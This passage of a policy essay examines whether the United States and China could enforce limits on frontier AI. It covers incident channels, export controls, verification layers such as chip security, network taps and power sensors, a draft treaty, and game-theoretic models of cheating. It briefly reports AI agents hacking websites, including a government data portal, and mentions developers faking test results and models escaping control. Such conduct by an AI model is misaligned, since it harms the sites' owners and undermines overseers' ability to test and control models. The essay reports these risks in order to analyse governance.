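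Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system would not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. This is plausible. In the previous section's model, false alarms make an agreement more fragile, and a working channel could prevent some of them by letting one side explain an accident before the other retaliates. War scares need not involve frontier models. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly nearly started a war between the two countries in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

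A channel between Washington and Beijing works only if someone answers, and their record is poor. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, also interviewed by Lim and Kok, doubts that the governments will use the new mechanism effectively and notes that it leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap because the developer would usually be the first to know about an incident like the Hugging Face hack.

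The answers to the five questions from the first section are equally weak here. The September text requires the governments to talk and to set up a channel, but it does not clearly require either government to report anything. Nobody checks whether a government has stayed silent about an incident, nobody has the authority to find it in breach, and there is no agreed penalty. When American officials concluded that Chinese companies were copying American models, they made the accusation in public, outside any joint procedure.

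Either side could leave the dialogue with few consequences, as the end of the Geneva talks showed. China likewise declined to continue nuclear arms talks after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. Because either side can suspend a dialogue like this to protest something unrelated, it might be one of the first things to stop in a crisis, when both would need it most.

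Military talks have also moved slowly. In September, China and the United States agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the memorandum was still unfinished by early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the delay to disagreement within the American administration.

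Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research group, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because Trump is confident America is ahead. If Chan is right, the talks depend partly on China staying behind.

### Rejecting global rules, restricting exports

At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it". In July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards at an AI conference in Shanghai. China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

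Each country's position suits its own interests. The leader has more to lose from a common limit, while a country that is behind can support global rules as long as they do not stop it catching up. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that might prevent this. China's support for global governance is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspectors in its own data centres.

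Both governments impose their own enforceable rules on AI-related technology. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but AsiaOne notes that they can rent computing power in overseas data centres that use them. On 19 November Bessent and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, sat beside Trump when he met Xi. Their departments had helped to draft the latest restrictions (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

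China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, though Xi gave Trump a warm welcome and both sides promised an action plan for a stable relationship. On 30 November China announced export controls of its own, which take effect on 29 December and cover certain legged robots, their joints and the software for training their models (Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026)). The commerce ministry justified the controls by citing the robots' military uses, such as reconnaissance (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026)). Restrictions on selected AI and biotech products are due to follow, according to a Reuters report cited in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German article for investors.

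Unlike the joint commitments, export controls have officials who decide on licences and can punish companies that evade them. But China did not agree to the American rule, and Washington has not made its removal conditional on China keeping any promise. A government could in theory offer to relax its controls in return for inspections, much as the EU withheld money from Hungary until it met conditions. But the American bargaining position may weaken over time. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it can still buy under licence because it is building its own, although he thought it was many years behind.

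The wish for a larger lead also makes such a trade harder. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States must be before it can safely slow down. Nobody gave a clear answer. Many wanted tighter export controls first, so that America would feel safe enough to slow down later. Qian thinks the fear of losing the race leads people to overrate China's progress. Some of that fear may be reasonable, since a rival's secret work is hard to measure, but without a stated target, people can keep demanding a bigger lead indefinitely.

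The two leaders' next chance to add anything is the G20 summit in Miami, where they plan to meet on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, citing the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the subjects. Several suspended trade restrictions return on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides extend the truce, so trade may take up most of the meeting.

### What wider bodies have adopted

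Outside the US–China talks, many more governments have agreed on texts about AI, but only the EU has attached penalties.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | What it asks for | Who checks | Penalty | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, including foreign companies that sell in the EU | Risk assessments, safety measures, incident reports | European Commission and national regulators | Fines | Loss of the EU market |
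| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | AI use that respects human rights and democracy | Other parties, through states' reports | None | Low |
| ASEAN guide (2024) | No | Good practice for organisations | Nobody | None | None |
| African Union strategy (2024) | No | National policies, skills and investment | No outside inspector | None | None |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | No | Nothing beyond taking part | Not applicable | None | None |

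The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating frontier AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act's other duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring.

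An American or Chinese company that sells a frontier model in Europe therefore has to tell the Commission more about its accidents than Washington and Beijing have publicly promised to tell each other. The EU doesn't need those governments' consent because it regulates companies that want its customers. Its fines on members work for the same reason, since they depend on money the EU controls. But a company can keep its most dangerous model off the European market, and the act does not apply to AI built solely for military or national security purposes. Foreign governments can also retaliate, and Trump has threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules.

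The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under Biden but is not bound to carry it out unless it ratifies it, which looks unlikely under Trump. China took no part in drafting the treaty and was never likely to join one built on democratic values. The treaty requires governments to make their own use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves them some choice about how to deal with private companies. It does not cover national defence. Members will report to one another, but even though they share democratic values, they have not agreed on penalties or a court to rule on complaints.

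ASEAN's guide avoids that problem because it is only voluntary advice. Its ministers endorsed it for organisations that develop or use AI in commercial and non-military settings, and in 2025 they added advice on generative AI. ASEAN's members could accept this easily because they can ignore any part of it. The African Union's strategy, which its ministers endorsed in July 2024, is mainly a development plan that encourages governments to write national policies, train people and build data centres. Few African Union members are close to building a frontier model, so a limit on such models would hardly constrain them, but they also have almost no means of imposing one on those who build them.

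The United Nations includes both rivals, the United States and China, and in 2024 its General Assembly adopted an AI resolution sponsored by each. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a laboratory or order a government to do anything.

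The panel could still be useful, because governments that rely on rival intelligence estimates might accept a shared account of what frontier models can do. Donno's work on election observers suggests that credible outside evidence makes a breach harder to ignore. To provide such evidence, the panel's experts would need access to the leading models, but the United States, which has most of them, opposes the project. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

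## Whether limits on frontier AI could be enforced between rival political systems

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September commits each government only to tell the other when something goes wrong. Other proposals would ask far more of them, so whether anyone could enforce an AI agreement depends largely on what it demands. The main options are:

- Incident notices, which oblige a government to tell the other about an AI accident, theft or attack.
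- Shared testing standards, which oblige both to have new models tested for agreed dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, before companies release them.
- Caps, which forbid anyone to train a model above a set size, or to deploy one that fails agreed conditions.

| | Incident notices | Testing standards | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government gives up | Some secrecy | Speed, and some say over what counts as safe | The chance to build a stronger model |
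| Gain from cheating | Usually small | Moderate: an earlier release | Possibly enormous |
| How others would notice | The victim often finds out | Retesting, if they can reach the model | Access to chips, data centres or staff |
| Shared values needed | Few | Agreement on what is dangerous | Few to set a number, more to change it |
| State capacity needed | Prompt reports from companies | Skilled testers | Control of every large cluster of chips |

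Rival governments have kept up systems for notifying each other of incidents before. The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres for exchanging warnings. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about cyber interference in the American election. A government gains little by hiding an accident that the victim will probably discover anyway. It has more reason to hide an incident that would reveal a secret programme, and the other side most needs to hear about those incidents.

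Testing standards are harder to check. Anyone can retest a model on public sale, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests miss models that a company or an army uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester and fake the results. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a partial remedy with the developer Anthropic, running confidential tests inside protected hardware. A deeper problem is that the science of testing is still immature, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A government could follow the standard honestly and still approve a dangerous model.

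### Whether a technical rule needs shared values

A cap on training compute can be as exact as the CFE Treaty's definition of a tank, because developers can count the calculations used to train a model. Two governments that disagree about elections and the press can still agree on a numerical limit.

Testing standards need more common ground, because someone has to decide which results are dangerous. Both governments have reason to fear AI that helps terrorists make a pathogen. But War on the Rocks notes that China also judges AI by the risks it poses to the Communist Party's rule. A standard that covered political speech would divide the two governments, so a workable standard would have to stick to risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control.

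Caps on the size of training runs become difficult when someone proposes to change the limit. Size is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be. Once governments have to judge whether a new training method is dangerous, or whether it is safe to lift the cap, they are interpreting an open-ended promise. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks expect governments to accept such promises only from partners they trust to interpret them in good faith. Rivals could probably agree on a narrow cap without sharing many values, but they would struggle to keep it up to date.

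### What inspectors would have to check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and Baker and colleagues base their scheme on this. Each government would declare where its large clusters of chips are and what they are doing. Inspectors would then have to verify that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large jobs, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. A government could cheat by evading any one of these checks.

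They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

| Layer | What it checks | What it might expose | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and model a chip used | Models and data, if the security fails | Partly built, not yet robust | Rivals may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Whether data moving between chips fits the declared work | Sensitive traffic | Needs research and new devices | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
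| Physical sensors | Whether power use fits the declared work | Samples of work handed over for rerunning | Needs research and new devices | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know | Trade secrets, if the rules are loose | Nearly ready | Depends on how many staff know, and their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Nearly ready | Some people lie well |
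| National intelligence | Anything spies can find | Potentially everything | In use | Other countries cannot check the evidence |

In the first layer, evidence comes from security features built into the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of each model trained and the code and data that went into it. Another feature, Confidential Computing, is meant to let an inspector's test run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's material. These features would give the most precise evidence of any layer, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own versions and those of its rival AMD. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips that an American company designed, or the reverse. Manufacturers can rarely repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing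 4 million H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments can take a simple device apart before anyone installs it. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts check whether it matches the declared work. This resembles the compromise at Resende, where inspectors measure what enters and leaves a hall of centrifuges they cannot see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that puts a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world and records a short digital fingerprint of the traffic. The paper leaves open how to rerun the computations, judge whether they were legal, and rule out hidden transmitters.

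Physical sensors would let inspectors account for a data centre's computing much as ABACC accounts for uranium. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors estimate from power readings that the chips were busy for 280,000 chip-days, and the declared work accounts for only 220,000, the operator has to explain the other 60,000. Inspectors would also rerun random pieces of the declared work on a computer cluster guarded by both sides to see whether the results match. A small hidden job could still go unnoticed within the margin of error, and this becomes more serious as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

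The remaining layers rely on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini names more than 1,200, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering asylum to informants' families and paying rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose programme has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could start using these methods quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely. Such teams could shrink as AI does more of the research.

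Scher and Thiergart describe three narrower jobs: finding the chips, ruling out large training runs on them, and checking that the model a company submits for testing is the one it uses. Inspectors could begin the first job almost at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. For the second, one method they prefer is limiting the connections between groups of chips. If 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with everything else, they can still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but they cannot efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. Inspectors could check these limits without seeing any code.

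Most of the other tools need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often take their place until they are ready. So the sooner governments signed an agreement, the more intrusive its inspections would have to be.

### Inspectors, laboratories and third countries

States have let rivals' inspectors into tank depots and uranium plants, but what a data centre holds is easier to steal, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. American officials who believe that Beijing knew about the copying of American models would be especially reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near those models.

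Governments would probably let inspectors count chips, read meters and check seals long before letting them read training code. Even a strong right of access may go unused. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but that no member has ever demanded one.

Each government would also have to answer for companies it does not fully control. The Straits Times reports that the sites OpenAI's agents hacked this year included an Australian government data portal. A similar accident could put a government in breach of an agreement it meant to keep. Baker and colleagues suggest judging governments by what they report. A host government should notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so other governments could treat its silence as a sign of complicity. This would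 give governments a reason to watch their companies, but also punish a government that was merely slow.

The United States and China have enough money and experts to supervise a few large developers, but they may not want to. Baker and colleagues describe both countries backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Research is harder to supervise than training. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so researchers who could not run large tests would make slower progress.

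Chips in third countries leave another gap, because the host could use them itself or rent them to a government that wanted to cheat. Only a handful of companies, led by TSMC in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, so the United States and China could together deny them to any host that refused inspections. Taiwan could not easily join such an agreement as a state, because Beijing claims it. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying that arrangement for AI.

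Control over chip supplies would not be perfect, as recent allegations that top-end chips were smuggled into China suggest. Washington also now uses its influence over those supplies to hold China back, and it would have to start sharing that influence with China.

### A full draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose leaders expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Its main rules are:

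- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
- Members ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or defeat the inspections.
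- Countries outside the treaty get no advanced AI chips.

The training cap of 10²⁴ calculations is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and some models in use in 2025 already exceeded it. The limit on chips supports this cap, because sixteen H100s running without a break would need about two years to reach it, although they would pass 10²² in about a week.

The United States and China would form an executive council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system. This arrangement reflects the two countries' power, but it repeats a weakness seen in the OSCE and elsewhere. Because the council approves short-notice inspections, the article on the council appears to let either country block an inspection of itself.

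The veto would also make the cap hard to tighten. The technical body's director could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of calculations, so the cap would in effect loosen while the council was deadlocked.

Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project by other means. This might work against a small country, but forcibly disrupting a project in the United States or China would mean a confrontation between nuclear powers. The more realistic penalty there is that the other country resumes its own development. The draft allows each to rely on its own intelligence services, which would at least let it decide for itself whether to resume.

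### How an AI agreement would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier arms and environmental agreements end and found that none specifies how to tell when its purpose has been achieved. Most instead have rules for how an unhappy member may leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events". North Korea used a similar clause in 2003 to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

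Finke looks for a condition that would tell governments when to raise a cap on training. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it does not show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, though experts disagree on how much would be enough. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could stage one.

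Because no condition is good enough yet, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to develop one. If members could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave sooner by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke includes this exit because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up, and would leave it out if there were no such country.

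Lawful exit is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other members learn of it on the first day and can prepare too. But four months' notice is little protection if the departing government has already built its data centres and planned its training run. A cap that covers only training would allow this. A known end date also weakens an agreement as it approaches, because governments have less future cooperation to lose. The option to extend the agreement helps only if governments expect to agree on an extension.

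### How much cheating would pay

The model in the section comparing the cases weighs what a government gains by cheating against what it loses if the others find out and the agreement collapses. For the patient government in that example, with c = 3, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, the detection chance needed simplifies to:

p ≥ (t − 3) / 18

| Payoff from cheating (t) | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 |
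| 12 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 1 |
| Above 21 | No detection rate deters |

If cheating yields 21, a government that is certain to be caught gets 21 and then 1 a year forever. Those later payoffs are worth 9 today, so the total is 30, the same as the value of honest cooperation.

An incident channel is at the other extreme. A side might get 3.2 by staying silent, and each side might get 2.8 if the channel is lost, which again gives a threshold of 0.11. The agreement is easy to keep because a side gains little by breaking it, even though the penalty is tiny.

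#### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

A secret lead in AI would be worth more than 21 if the rival could never recover from it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues fear that AI able to do AI research could produce far stronger systems within months or a few years. A government that built such systems first might be able to disable its rival's weapons or shut down the rival's AI projects.

A lead may also be temporary. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, and followers learn from leaders. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, although that figure follows from the scenario's assumptions. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last, but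 an agreement has to deter governments that think it might.

The formula above assumes that a cheat always keeps the lead it gains. But if inspectors discover a secret training run halfway through, the other side could resume work before the lead is usable. Gan models this case, in which a cheat caught in time gets only an ordinary race. With the numbers used here, honest cooperation is worth 30 in total and a race is worth 10. If a decisive lead were worth 50, complying would be at least as good as cheating when the chance of timely detection was at least (50 − 30) / (50 − 10), or 0.5. If the lead were worth 110, the chance would have to be at least 0.8. So inspections could deter cheating even when a lead is very valuable, provided inspectors are quick as well as thorough.

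In Gan's own example, about a 32 percent chance of detection within a year is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is only slightly more rewarding than cooperating. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Leaders who believed that a rival's success would be a disaster would hardly accept those odds.

#### Why time runs out

Gan's main result is that the longer a pause lasts, the less time there is to respond to cheating. Chip factories keep producing, so a government that starts cheating in the second year has more computing power and catches up faster than one that cheats at the start. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start but under six months if it waits two years. Monitoring must become more intensive to compensate, and after 18.9 months it costs more than cooperation is worth.

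Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. If the two countries also did the same safety research and verified it, the agreement could last 25.5 months even without cheaper monitoring. Between countries of equal ability, with a 12-month lead counting as decisive, cooperation lasts only 12.4 months. These figures come from invented payoffs and are not forecasts, but all fall well short of Finke's five years. An agreement would probably last longer if it also limited chip production, which Baker and colleagues mention as a costly way to buy time.

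#### What fear of losing control would change

A government may worry about losing control of a model it trained in secret, which lowers t, the value of cheating. It may also fear the race that would follow if the agreement collapsed, which lowers d. Suppose d falls from 1 to −2, meaning that a race is worse than having no AI at all. The threshold becomes (t − 3) / 45, so when t is 21, deterring cheating takes a detection chance of 0.4 instead of certainty. If the fear of losing control also cuts t to 12, a chance of 0.2 is enough.

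The lower threshold is enough only if both governments feel this fear. Fear can also make the threat of retaliation less believable. Gan finds that if a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather let a rival cheat than race against it, so no amount of monitoring deters the rival. After about six months of safety research during the pause, racing looks survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement brings so little benefit that it hardly justifies the monitoring.

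### The optimists and the sceptics

The best-known optimistic plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its chips, inspectors audit the data centres, and training takes place only at audited sites. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that the aim is to avoid the risks so that people can enjoy the benefits.

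The strongest argument that rival states could enforce limits on frontier AI is that AI is in some ways easier to control than older weapons. Two countries lead the field, a few companies make the chips, and a large data centre is expensive and hard to keep secret. Neither government would benefit from a system that escaped everyone's control.

Sceptics point first to AI's usefulness. War on the Rocks argues that because the same AI serves civilians and armies, cheating is hard to detect and governments are unwilling to reveal what they have. Great powers will hesitate to give up military advantages in advance when nobody knows how large those advantages will be. They show little interest even in familiar kinds of arms control, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development reject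 the premise that superintelligence must end in disaster.

Optimists reply that political will can change quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperation, and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might do the same. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty lacks political will today, and propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

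The sceptics at War on the Rocks would welcome the early stages, since they favour a crisis channel for its own sake, but they warn that talks can become an end in themselves. A shock could instead lead a government to race harder if it suspected the other side of causing the disaster.

The sceptics' strongest argument against caps is that reaching a given ability takes less and less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, below the threshold at which their treaty requires inspectors. A single invention can also sharply reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of about seven.

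They propose banning the research that lowers the cost. Scher guesses that criminalizing it would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The ban would also have to cover experiments that use only a few chips, the kind inspectors are least able to find.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They propose using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments understand each new ability and have defences ready before it spreads. This more modest aim seems more defensible, because inspectors would need to find only the largest projects, and only for a few years at a time. The value of those years would depend on whether developers used them to learn to control the next models.
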